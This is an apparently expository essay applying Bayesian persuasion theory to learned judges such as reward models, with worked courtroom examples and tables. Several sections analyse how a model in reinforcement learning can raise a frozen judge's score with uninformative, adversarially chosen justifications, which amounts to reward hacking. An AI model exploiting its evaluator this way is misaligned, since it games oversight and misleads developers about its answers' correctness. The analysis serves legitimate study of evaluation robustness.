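# Persuasion theory when the receiver is a fixed learned model

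## The Bayesian receiver and the learned judge

In economics, persuasion means trying to change what someone does by controlling the information they get, rather than by paying or forcing them. In the models, a sender chooses a message, and a receiver sees it and acts. The receiver's best action depends on a fact that economists call the state, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The sender wants a particular action and may not care whether it fits the state.

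Most of this theory assumes a Bayesian receiver, who knows how the sender chooses messages and uses Bayes's rule to update her beliefs on new evidence. Machine learning has produced another kind of receiver, the learned judge. Developers of language models use other models to score answers, and those scores determine which behaviour training reinforces. A learned judge maps a text to a number or a verdict, and nothing in its construction guarantees that the output accounts for how the writer chose that text.

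### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor (the sender) wants a judge (the receiver) to convict a defendant. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3 (the prior). The judge gets utility 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she convicts when she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, convicts. The prosecutor gets utility 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

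The prosecutor controls the investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. He must report the result in full, whatever it is. Formally, he picks a signalling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time.

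He can do better with a test that errs in one direction only. Let the test return g ("guilty") for every guilty defendant, and let it also return g for an innocent one with probability q. Otherwise it returns i ("innocent"). After g, the judge's posterior, meaning her probability of guilt once she has the message, is

P(guilty | g) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so q can go as high as 3/7, and the prosecutor chooses that value. Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge convicts all 60.

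The judge convicts when she sees g, knowing the false-alarm rate and knowing that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as he could. She correctly believes that the chance of guilt given g is one half.

The scheme has two features that Kamenica and Gentzkow show hold far more widely. First, when the judge acquits, which is the action the prosecutor likes least, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If some guilty defendants produced the message i, the prosecutor could gain convictions by moving them to g. Second, when the judge convicts, she is only just willing to, because her confidence in the defendant's guilt is exactly 0.5. If it were higher, the prosecutor could add more innocent defendants to the g group and still have everyone in it convicted.

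### Bayes plausibility and the concave envelope

The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate above 60% by using more messages or subtler tests. Suppose a scheme leads to conviction in a share c of cases. The judge's posterior is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the rest, so her average posterior is at least 0.5c. That average must equal the prior of 0.3, so c cannot exceed 0.6.

The argument depends on the receiver's posteriors, averaged over the messages she might get, being equal to her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility, and statisticians know it as the martingale property. It means a sender can spread out a Bayesian's beliefs but can't change their average. In the example, the judge holds a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 and a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is her prior. Little (2023)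 explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that if she expected the message to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some signalling scheme. This makes the theory tractable, because the sender can choose the posteriors he wants and work back to the scheme, rather than start from tests and witnesses. The probability of a message in a given state is the posterior for that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior for the state. For message g and an innocent defendant, that gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is 3/7 again.

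We can then choose the posteriors on a graph. Put the judge's probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 for probabilities below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. A scheme with two messages gives two points on this graph, and its average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1). At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

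Drawing the best line for every possible prior traces out the concave envelope, the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below the payoff. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the concave closure.) Here it equals 2μ for a prior μ up to 0.5 and stays at 1 after that. The envelope's value at the prior is the most the sender can get, and he gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope lies above the payoff there. So a sender does best to reveal nothing if his payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, and everything if it is convex. The prosecutor's payoff is a step function, which is neither, so his best signal reveals only part of the truth.

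The technique is older than its use for persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. One concern at the agency was that American negotiating strategy might reveal facts about the country's arsenal. With more than three states, the envelope can no longer be drawn, but it still yields general properties of the best scheme.

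### What the receiver must know and do

In Kamenica's statement of the model, the order of events is fixed. The sender chooses a scheme, and the receiver observes which scheme he chose. Chance then settles the state and, through the scheme, the message. The receiver sees the message and acts. For the prosecutor's calculation to come out right, the receiver needs all of the following:

- the prior, which must be the same as the sender's;
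- the signalling scheme, including the probabilities of messages she did not get;
- Bayes's rule, applied without error;
- a best response, meaning the action with the highest expected utility given her posterior.

The optimal scheme leaves no margin for failure in any of these strict requirements. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with a seller of apples. One apple in three is good, and the buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 on a bad one. The seller calls every good apple "probably good" and says the same of a bad one with probability 0.499. A buyer with the right prior buys whenever she hears those words, which is about two thirds of the time. A buyer whose prior is 0.32 instead of 1/3 never buys, because even after hearing them her posterior is just below one half.

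A receiver who meets the requirements is guaranteed to do at least as well, on average, as she would by ignoring the message. Let a₀ be the action she would take with no message. After any message, she can still choose a₀, and she picks the action with the highest expected utility under her new belief, so she expects to do at least as well as she would with a₀. Because her beliefs average back to the prior, the value of always choosing a₀, averaged over all messages, equals its value with no message, so she does at least that well on average.

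The example of the judge shows how weak the guarantee can be. Without a message, the judge acquits everybody and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's test, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right in 70 cases. She is no less accurate than before, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation and 30 innocent people are convicted.

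The proof implicitly assumes that the receiver's estimates are correct. Kamenica makes the point in terms of calibration, which means that among all the cases in which a Bayesian receiver assigns the state a given probability, the state should turn out true in that share of them. This holds only if the receiver is right about which scheme the sender is using. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that where persuasion regularly leaves receivers worse off, limited rationality may be involved.

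### Commitment, cheap talk and disclosure

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate also depends on his committing to a scheme before he learns the result, so that he cannot misreport it afterwards. In cheap talk, the sender makes no such commitment. He chooses his message after learning the state, nobody can check it, and it has no direct effect on payoffs. A sender who always wants a higher action, and cares about nothing else, cannot persuade a Bayesian this way, as Little proves. If some message worked, he would send it in every state, and it would then carry no information. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, confirm that cheap talk yields no convictions in the courtroom example. Verifiable evidence, which the sender can withhold but not forge, gives a result in between. A prosecutor who knows the truth and can prove it shows his proof when the defendant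 is guilty, so the judge takes his silence as a sign of innocence (the simplest case of "unraveling") and convicts 30% of defendants.

The same graph shows the value of commitment. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) reports a result by Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid that, when the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, the best cheap-talk payoff is the quasiconcave envelope of the payoff function. This envelope fills in dips but does not draw chords across steps. The prosecutor's payoff function is a step with no dip, so its quasiconcave envelope at 0.3 is 0. Its concave envelope there is 0.6, so commitment is worth 0.6 to him.

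Economists disagree about how often real senders can commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the examples of prosecutors, whom American law requires to hand over evidence that favours the accused, schools with published grading policies, and clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling anyone. Little thinks the assumption fits most political communication poorly and that the insights from such models are mainly technical. The dispute matters less for setting an upper limit on persuasion, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than commitment does. A sender can therefore persuade a Bayesian judge with a prior of 0.3 at most 60% of the time, with or without commitment.

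### Learned judges

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores a response y to a request x. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that score highly. Developers want a reward model because this process needs scores for far more responses than people could read. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main designs.

The scalar design, which Wang and colleagues call discriminative, starts from a language model already trained on text and adds a final layer that turns its internal representation into a single number. The training examples are pairs of responses to the same request, with a label for the preferred one. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity small on average, where a is the preferred response and b the other:

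−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, which estimates how often the people who labelled the data would prefer one response to the other. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a request would not change the loss, so a score is not a probability that the answer is correct. If the labellers tend to prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a model that fits their labels well will score the fluent one higher.

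The generative design keeps the language model's ability to write. The model receives an instruction, the request and two responses, and training raises the probability of the label, A or B, that matches the human preference. Newer versions write an analysis of both responses before giving the label. Other judges are general-purpose language models that are prompted to compare two responses, with no special training. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) treats these as a separate family from scalar and generative reward models, and describes them as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they follow no structured procedure. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) instead classes the prompted judge as a generative reward model, and as the most common kind. Training methods have changed quickly. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language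 Human Feedback* (2026), developers first refined prompts, then fine-tuned models on examples and preference pairs, and more recently took up reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

A generative judge can also supply a number, usually the probability it gives to the label for a response when comparing that response with a reference. Wang and colleagues give reasons for not reading this number, which lies between 0 and 1, as a posterior. When the judge writes out its reasoning first, the label probabilities often collapse and become poorly calibrated. Repeated comparisons can also form a cycle, in which the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. This could not happen if the receiver ranked responses by a single expected utility.

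In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is the sender. Its parameters are adjusted to maximise the average of r(x, o) over the responses o that it generates, while the parameters of r stay fixed. In a small comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar judge and a generative judge from the same small language model on the same preference data. The generative judge was clearly better at picking the preferred response in a fixed list of pairs, but it lost much of this advantage when its label probabilities served as rewards. They call the result preliminary and attribute the loss to converting comparisons into scores.

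The responses a judge scores usually contain more than an answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the request is to explain why the sky appears blue, and the response is an explanation with no separate answer to extract. Responses in mathematics or programming often do contain a separate answer, but it may be hard to assess without solving the problem again. Written steps give the judge something to check, so a justification can carry real evidence, but it also comes from the party whose score is at stake. In the terms of persuasion theory, the state is whether the answer is correct, the message is the answer with its justification, and the receiver's action is the score.

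### Queries, gradients and adversarial examples

A sender who faces a learned judge may be able to test messages before sending one. Query access lets the sender submit trial messages and see the judge's response, which may be a full score or only a verdict. Gradient access, which normally requires the judge's parameters, also lets the sender compute how the score would change with small changes to the input. The gradient gives the direction in which to alter every part of a message at once, which the sender would otherwise have to work out from the responses to many trial messages.

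The prosecutor can predict the judge's response because he knows her prior and her preferences. But he could learn nothing by asking her in advance how she responds to g, because her answer would depend on how often his test returns g for innocent people. The scores of the learned judges described above are functions of the input, so a message gets the same score in a trial as in the actual evaluation, or the same distribution of scores if the judge samples its text at random.

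Rehearsal makes it possible to find adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed so that a model's output changes but the correct output does not. Suppose a toy image classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. A photograph of a dog has a total of −0.5. If a sender moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, each pixel adds 0.0001 to the total, which rises by 1 to +0.5. The classifier now outputs "cat", though nobody looking at the picture would notice the change. The weights are the gradient in this example, so a sender with gradient access would know which way to move each pixel. For a learned judge of text, the counterpart is a wrong answer that has been reworded to score higher but is still just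 as wrong.

Nothing like this can happen to the judge in the courtroom for long, because she would stop responding to a message that the prosecutor sent regardless of guilt. Suppose instead that she always convicted on g and acquitted on i, whatever test produced the message. The prosecutor would then choose a test that returned g for everyone. She would convict all 100 defendants and be right about 30 of them, whereas she would be right about 70 if she ignored him. The 60% ceiling on convictions and her guarantee would no longer hold.

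A reward model with frozen parameters resembles this second judge, at least in form. Experiments must determine how closely its scores behave like a Bayesian's beliefs, since training on human judgments may have taught it to discount self-serving arguments somewhat. So which conclusions of persuasion theory still hold when a learned judge replaces the Bayesian one: the limit that the prior sets on persuasion, beliefs that are right on average, the protection against harm, or the value of commitment?

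## Setting up the sender's problem when the receiver is a fixed function

The sender's problem is much simpler when the receiver is a frozen model, because he only needs to know what the model outputs for each input. With a Bayesian receiver, he has to work out how she will interpret his whole strategy.

### The receiver as a function

Let ω be the state, such as guilt or innocence, with prior probability μ(ω). Let the case c be everything the receiver sees that the sender did not write, such as the charge against a defendant or the request a language model is answering. The sender knows ω and c and picks a message m from the set M(ω, c) of available messages. The receiver responds with f(m, c), which may be an estimate of the probability of guilt, a score or a verdict. A receiver is fixed if f stays the same whatever rule the sender uses to choose m.

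The sender's payoff depends on the response and perhaps on the state, and some messages may cost him something to send. In each state and case, he therefore solves

maximise u(f(m, c), ω) − cost(m, ω) over all m in M(ω, c).

Economists have studied receivers of this kind under the name of credulity. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) model a financial analyst who knows and exploits the rule investors use to turn messages into actions. The investors take the analyst's forecast literally or, more generally, follow some rule that does not come from equilibrium reasoning.

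Computer scientists reached a similar problem by studying classifiers. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a player called Jury publishes a classifier f that outputs 1 or −1. A second player, Contestant, has true features x but may present different features y, chosen to maximise f(y) minus the cost of changing x into y. The paper's example is a school that favours applicants from homes with many books, because the number of books predicts success at school. Parents who learn of this can buy books to improve their child's chances of admission, even if nobody will read them.

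*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) reports that most later work on the subject also takes the classifier as given. The terms "sender" and "receiver" apply easily here. For example, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (2019) describes an attacker's input as a message to the classifier that may or may not be truthful.

### What drops out of the theory

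Suppose the sender uses a signalling scheme π, where π(m | ω) is the probability of message m in state ω. For a given case, which we can leave out of the notation, his expected payoff is

Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_m π(m | ω) [u(f(m), ω) − cost(m, ω)].

Because f does not depend on π, the part of this sum for guilty defendants depends only on the sender's choices for them, and likewise for the innocent. He can maximise each part separately by always sending the message with the highest value in the square brackets.

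The sum does not split up this way with a Bayesian receiver, because her response to m depends on her posterior, which depends on how likely m is in every state. When the prosecutor sends g for more innocent defendants, g becomes weaker evidence against the guilty ones too, which is why he stops at 3/7. A fixed f gives the same response to m however likely m is in each state, so the states are not linked.

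Commitment therefore has no value to the sender. He picks the best message for each state whether he writes his rule in advance or waits until he has learned the state. He also gains nothing by randomising, whereas the prosecutor's best test against a Bayesian had to treat some innocent defendants differently from others. He does not need the prior either. If his payoff is the same in every state, and he can send any given message with the same effort in every state, he does not need to know the state. A language model in training can therefore raise its score without being able to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

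*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) makes a related observation about a game with many rounds. In each round, the receiver uses what it has learned so far to choose a response to every possible signal, and the sender then chooses a scheme, which the receiver does not see. Lin and Chen point out that Bayesian persuasion and cheap talk are equivalent in this setting. The sender gains nothing by committing to a scheme, because the receiver has already chosen its responses without seeing it. Commitment raised the prosecutor's conviction rate from 0 to 60% against a Bayesian judge, but it has no effect on the rate against a fixed judge, which can be anything from 0 to 100% depending on f.

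Bayes plausibility no longer limits the sender. The true frequencies of guilt after each message still average to the prior, whatever the receiver does. But the 60% ceiling also required the judge's estimates to equal those frequencies, and the values of f need not equal them. The average of f over the messages sent can lie anywhere between its lowest and highest values among the available messages. A sender who wants a high response in every state can look for the message with the highest f and doesn't need the concave envelope.

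The usual notion of equilibrium is also mostly unnecessary. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines it, the sender's strategy is a best response to the receiver's, the receiver's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, and her beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes's rule wherever the rule applies. A fixed receiver need not meet either of the last two conditions, so the analyst only has to solve the sender's maximisation problem, rather than find strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

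The condition on beliefs also protects a receiver from systematic error. Kartik and colleagues define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them to one's own advantage, and they note that traditional equilibrium analysis does not allow for such beliefs. Without the condition, a receiver can hold false beliefs repeatedly.

### A judge trained on other senders

A learned judge gets its f from data produced by earlier senders. Suppose developers train a model on reports from investigators who had no stake in the verdicts. The investigators wrote "guilty" for 90% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. As before, 30 defendants in 100 are guilty, so "guilty" appears in 27 + 7 = 34 reports and "innocent" in 3 + 63 = 66.

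If the model is trained to minimise the squared error of its estimates, it will learn to output the share of defendants who are guilty when the report uses a given word. That share is 27/34, or 0.79, for "guilty" and 3/66, or 0.05, for "innocent". The model convicts when its estimate is at least 0.5. On reports like those in its training data, it correctly convicts 27 defendants and correctly acquits 63, so it is right 90% of the time.

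Now a prosecutor who wants convictions takes over writing the reports, and he can write either word without penalty. Since the model convicts at 0.79 but not at 0.05, he writes "guilty" about everyone. The model then convicts everyone, like the judge who always convicted on g. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, below the 70% it would have achieved by ignoring the reports.

The calibration gap for a message m is the receiver's estimate after m minus the true frequency of the state among the cases in which the sender now sends m. The prosecutor reports "guilty" for every defendant, so the true frequency is 0.30 and the gap is 0.79 − 0.30 = 0.49. The table compares him with other senders who face the same model.

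| Who writes the reports | "Guilty" reports per 100 | Estimate after "guilty" | True frequency | Calibration gap | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original investigators | 34 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 | 90 |
| A sender who knows the truth and reports it | 30 | 0.79 | 1.00 | −0.21 | 100 |
| A sender using the best test against a Bayesian | 60 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 70 |
| A sender who always writes "guilty" | 100 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 30 |

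If the prosecutor reports every guilty defendant and a share q of the innocent ones as guilty, the model gives 100 − 70q correct verdicts per 100 defendants. Once q passes 3/7, this number falls below 70 and a Bayesian judge would stop convicting. The model still convicts, so the prosecutor has no reason to keep q at or below 3/7.

The model learned f correctly from the investigators' reports. Bayes's rule, applied to their scheme, gives 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79, the same number the model learned. But the prosecutor now writes the reports, and the model still behaves like a Bayesian who believes the investigators do. A Bayesian who knew about the prosecutor would leave her estimate at 0.3 and acquit everyone.

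Testing the model on more of the investigators' reports would not reveal this, because it would still be 90% accurate on them. Hardt and colleagues trace the general problem to the assumption in machine learning that new cases follow the same distribution as the training data. People who know something about the classifier and care about its decisions have a reason to break that assumption.

Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, bound how much a sender can gain when the receiver departs slightly from ideal behaviour. Their receiver may take any action whose expected utility is within γ of the best. Under conditions that the courtroom example meets, no scheme gives the sender more than his usual optimum plus γ / (μ_min Δ), where μ_min is the prior probability of the least likely state and Δ is the smallest utility gap between the right action and a wrong one. In the courtroom,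 μ_min is 0.3 and Δ is 1, so a judge who tolerates a loss of 0.03 will convict at most 70% of defendants, compared with at most 60% for a judge who always takes the best action.

This theorem does not cover the stale model. When the prosecutor always writes "guilty", convicting is right 30% of the time and acquitting would be right 70%, so the model's loss is 0.4. The model had zero loss against the investigators, but the theorem uses its loss against the current scheme. Chen and Lin note that their upper bound does not carry over to a receiver that learns from past rounds and cannot see the current scheme. A sender may also make the model stale himself. In an example from Lin and Chen, the sender uses two signals honestly for half of the rounds and then swaps their meanings. He earns an average of about 1/2 per round, while he could get at most 0 from a Bayesian receiver.

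Learned rules can also fail because they are too simple. Cho and Libgober (2021), in *Machine Learning for Strategic Inference*, study algorithms that choose the best-fitting rule from a limited set, using data from interactions with a strategic sender. They build on Ariel Rubinstein's 1993 result about buyers who can only use a price threshold and must make the same decision about all prices on the same side of it. A seller can randomise his prices so that these buyers make bad decisions. Cho and Libgober show that an algorithm can come close to rational behaviour by combining many simple rules, if the best of them always does somewhat better than guessing.

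In the courtroom example, limiting the judge to simple rules would not by itself let the prosecutor win convictions in more than 60% of cases. Suppose the judge uses whichever available rule makes the fewest errors against the current prosecutor, and that one available rule is to acquit everyone. That rule makes 30 errors per 100 cases, because 30 defendants are guilty, so the chosen rule makes at most 30. If the chosen rule convicts G guilty defendants and I innocent ones, it makes (30 − G) + I errors, so I cannot exceed G. Since G is at most 30, there are at most 60 convictions. The prosecutor can get 100 because the judge's model was fitted to someone else's reports.

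### Informative persuasion and exploitation

The prosecutor's "guilty" resembles an adversarial example, since it changes the model's output without making the defendants any guiltier. An adversarial example is usually defined as one that changes the output but not the correct output. If the correct output means the true state, this definition is too broad here, because no message changes the true state. Even a genuine DNA match, which may turn an acquittal into a conviction, doesn't change whether the defendant committed the crime. The test should instead be whether the sender would have been less likely to send the message if the state had been different.

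Let p(m) be the true frequency of guilt among the cases in which the sender sends m, and write μ for the prior probability of guilt. The movement of the receiver's estimate away from the prior then has two parts:

f(m) − μ = [p(m) − μ] + [f(m) − p(m)].

The difference p(m) − μ is how far the message should move someone who knows the sender's scheme. The rest of the change in the receiver's estimate, f(m) − p(m), is the calibration gap. The message "guilty" raises the estimate by 0.49 whether it comes from the investigators or from the prosecutor who always writes it. That rise was all information when the investigators wrote the message, but it is all calibration gap when the prosecutor does.

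Ordinary informative persuasion occurs when a message is more likely in some states than in others and f moves to match p(m). The sender's problem becomes a search for adversarial examples when the message he chooses is equally likely in every state but changes f anyway. Many cases fall in between. For example, if the sender gives the stale model the test that works best against a Bayesian, information accounts for 0.20 of the rise and the gap for 0.29.

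An auditor cannot tell from a message's wording which kind of persuasion it is. The investigators and the prosecutor use the same word and differ only in their rules for choosing it. To classify the message, the auditor needs either the true outcomes in the cases where the sender used it or other evidence about when he would have sent it.

Comparing the average estimate with the prior can reveal a calibration gap but can't rule one out. The true frequencies average to the prior, so if the average of f differs from the prior, at least one message has a calibration gap. But gaps for different messages can cancel. A sender who wrote "guilty" about a random 34% of defendants would produce the same average estimate as the investigators, 0.3, although his reports contained no information.

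Suppose a sender wants a high response in every state and can send any message at the same cost in every state. If he searches well enough, he will find the message m with the highest f and send it regardless of the state, which makes it uninformative. (If several messages tie for the highest value, he might choose among them in an informative way, but he has no reason to.) Under the old senders, f averaged to the prior. Unless f gave every message the same value, its highest value is therefore above the prior, and the calibration gap at the sender's optimum is positive, however accurate f was on the training data.

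When the receiver judges written answers, the sender chooses the answer as well as the argument for it, and can raise f(m, c) by solving the problem correctly. If the judge can check the steps, a false step lowers the score, and the highest-scoring response may well be right. The sender can exploit only what the judge cannot check. The judge's limits are also why p(m) has to be a frequency over problems that look alike to the judge. An arithmetic question determines its own answer, so a message about it would give no information to a judge with unlimited time.

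The sender's goals also matter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) assumes that an attacker succeeds exactly when he causes a labelling error, and warns that this framework may miss something important when he has an easier way to get what he wants. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) contrasts attackers who try to make a classifier err with strategic users, who change their features at a cost to get a favourable prediction. The prosecutor is a strategic user because he values correct and wrongful convictions equally. He has no reason to mislead the model about guilty defendants, who account for 30 of his 100 convictions.

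The calibration gap averages over these cases. To assess a single case, we can use Sobel's distinction between deception and damage. Roughly, a message is deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth, and damaging if the sender could have brought about a better decision by acting differently. When the prosecutor writes "guilty" about an innocent defendant, the message is both deceptive and damaging, because "innocent" would have lowered the estimate to 0.05 and led to an acquittal. When he writes it about a guilty defendant, the message is neither. The estimate is then 0.21 too low, but the only other message would have lowered it further. A third wording that raised the estimate for an innocent defendant from 0.05 to 0.40 would deceive the model without changing the verdict. In reinforcement learning, that increase would still matter,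 because the score itself determines what training reinforces.

Sobel's definition allows deception even in equilibrium, unlike that of Kartik and colleagues. It would cover the Bayesian judge's conviction of 30 innocent defendants, because message i would have led her to acquit them. She has no calibration gap, but she cannot tell which defendants with message g are innocent.

### Limits on the sender

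When a sender wants the same response in every state, his messages to a fixed receiver will be informative only if something other than that preference makes them depend on the state. Lying may take more effort or bring a greater penalty than honesty, or the false message may not be available to him.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) lists several sources of lying costs, including audits with penalties, the work of falsifying records, and people's dislike of lying. He multiplies the cost by a number k. At k = 0 lying has no cost (cheap talk), and when k is very large the sender is almost truthful. For values in between, the sender exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and adjusts for it, so the exaggeration does not systematically deceive her.

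A fixed receiver makes no such adjustment. Suppose it takes a claim about quality at face value, so that f(m) = m, and that the scale has no upper limit. The true quality is t, and the sender's payoff is m − k(m − t)². Setting the derivative 1 − 2k(m − t) to zero gives

m = t + 1 / (2k).

Every claim is 0.1 too high when k = 5 and 0.01 too high when k = 50. The messages are fully informative, since anyone who knew k could subtract the exaggeration and recover t exactly. The receiver still always overestimates quality, because its rule does not subtract anything.

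Kartik and colleagues find the same pattern in a market that contains both kinds of investor, again with no upper limit on what the analyst can claim. Suppose a share n of investors take the forecast literally, the rest decode it correctly, and the analyst wants the average estimate to be b above the true value x. If he announces x + b/n, the average is n(x + b/n) + (1 − n)x, which equals x + b. With one credulous investor in five and b = 2, he announces a figure 10 above the truth. The credulous investors believe it, and the others learn the true value. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, likewise find that when the receiver may be naive, language is inflated and actions are biased, but the information is more precise than a fully strategic receiver would get. Credulous receivers can therefore help sophisticated ones, at the expense of the credulous.

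When the response is a verdict, the prosecutor lies only if the cost of lying is below a threshold. A conviction is worth 1 to him, so the threshold is 1. (It is 2 in Hardt and colleagues' model, because their classifier's output rises from −1 to 1.) If lying costs him 1.1 in every case, he reports truthfully and the stale model gets all 100 verdicts right. If it costs 0.9, he always writes "guilty" and the model gets 30 right. If the cost is below 1 for only half of the innocent defendants, the model gets 65 right, fewer than the 70 it would get right by ignoring the reports and acquitting everyone. Using the reports does no harm only if the cost deters him from lying about at least four sevenths of the innocent defendants.

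Lowering the sender's payoff for sending a message helps only if the payoff falls more for false messages than for true ones. A fee on every "guilty" report would be the same whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. Hardt and colleagues give a better example from spam filtering. A spammer can make a message look innocent by removing its malware link, but then the message no longer serves his purpose. A model trained on a judge's score faces no such loss by default. Its reward is the score, so a false justification lowers its payoff no more than a true one does unless the developers add a penalty.

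Restricting the messages a sender can use can have the same effect as placing a very large penalty on the others. Sobel models disclosure games this way, making the penalty for false claims so large that the sender never makes one, though the sender may still withhold information. A fixed judge that convicts on proof and acquits on silence then convicts 30% of defendants, as the Bayesian judge did. But this result depends on the value f assigns to silence, which training may have set badly.

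Other restrictions don't depend on the truth. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* describes restrictions that range from allowing only changes a human can't detect to allowing any input. A rule that allows only small changes may limit how far a sender can raise f. But if the sender can reword a wrong answer as freely as a right one, the rewording carries no information about whether the answer is right.

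The receiver can also ignore the messages, in which case f is the same for every message. The sender then has no influence and, as Sobel points out, cannot deceive the receiver. If the stale model ignored the reports, it would get 70 verdicts right against any prosecutor, but also only 70 with the honest investigators, whose reports could have raised the number to 90.

A receiver may do better by ignoring some distinctions between reports and keeping others. In an example from *Shannon meets Myerson* (2020), the sender observes 0, 1 or 2 and reports a number to a receiver who wants to recover the observed one. If the receiver takes every report literally, the sender reports 0 as 1, and the receiver never recovers 0. Suppose the receiver instead reads a report of 1 as 2 and takes the other reports literally. It can no longer recover 1, but it recovers both 0 and 2, because reporting 0 as 1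 would no longer get the sender the response he wanted. This rule is as fixed as the stale model's, but it is designed around the sender's preferences.

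## Choosing a model for a receiver that updates imperfectly

A Bayesian judge adjusts fully when the prosecutor changes his test, while a fixed receiver does not adjust at all. Many receivers fall between the two. They trust a message less once the sender uses it more freely, but they get the size of the correction wrong. The sender's gain depends on the kind of mistake the receiver makes, and some mistakes make her harder to persuade.

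### Distorted posteriors

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies receivers who act as if they worked out the correct posterior and then distorted it in a fixed way. If Bayes's rule, applied to the sender's actual scheme, gives the posterior ν, the receiver believes D(ν) instead. The distortion function D may depend on the prior, but it must be the same for every scheme and every message.

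The sender, who knows D and makes no mistakes himself, can use almost the same graph as before. He can still produce any set of correct posteriors that averages to the prior. So we put ν on the horizontal axis, and on the vertical axis the payoff he gets when the receiver acts on D(ν). The concave envelope of this distorted payoff, read off at the prior, is the most he can get by sending messages. (He may do better by sending none, because D can change the receiver's belief even when a message contains no information.)

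For the prosecutor, this means finding t, the lowest correct posterior at which the judge convicts. If t is above the prior of 0.3, the best line runs from (0, 0) to (t, 1), and its height at the prior, 0.3/t, is the conviction rate. With a Bayesian judge, t is 0.5 and the conviction rate is 60%.

Suppose the judge is conservative, and gives the correct posterior ν a weight of 0.8 and the prior of 0.3 a weight of 0.2. Her estimate is 0.8ν + 0.2 × 0.3, which reaches 0.5 when ν is 0.55. The prosecutor therefore gets convictions in 0.3 / 0.55 = 54.5% of cases.

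A judge who neglects the base rate might raise the prior odds to the power 0.5 before applying Bayes's rule, which moves them from 3/7, or about 0.43, to about 0.6547. She then multiplies the result by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message for a guilty defendant divided by its probability for an innocent one. If the test flags every guilty defendant and a share q of the innocent ones, this ratio is 1/q for a flagged defendant. She convicts a flagged defendant if 0.6547/q is at least 1, so the prosecutor can raise q to 0.6547. The conviction rate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6547, or about 75.8%.

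| Judge | Correct posterior needed to convict | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.55 | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| Neglects the base rate | 0.40 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| Fixed, always convicts on "guilty" | none | 100 | 30 |

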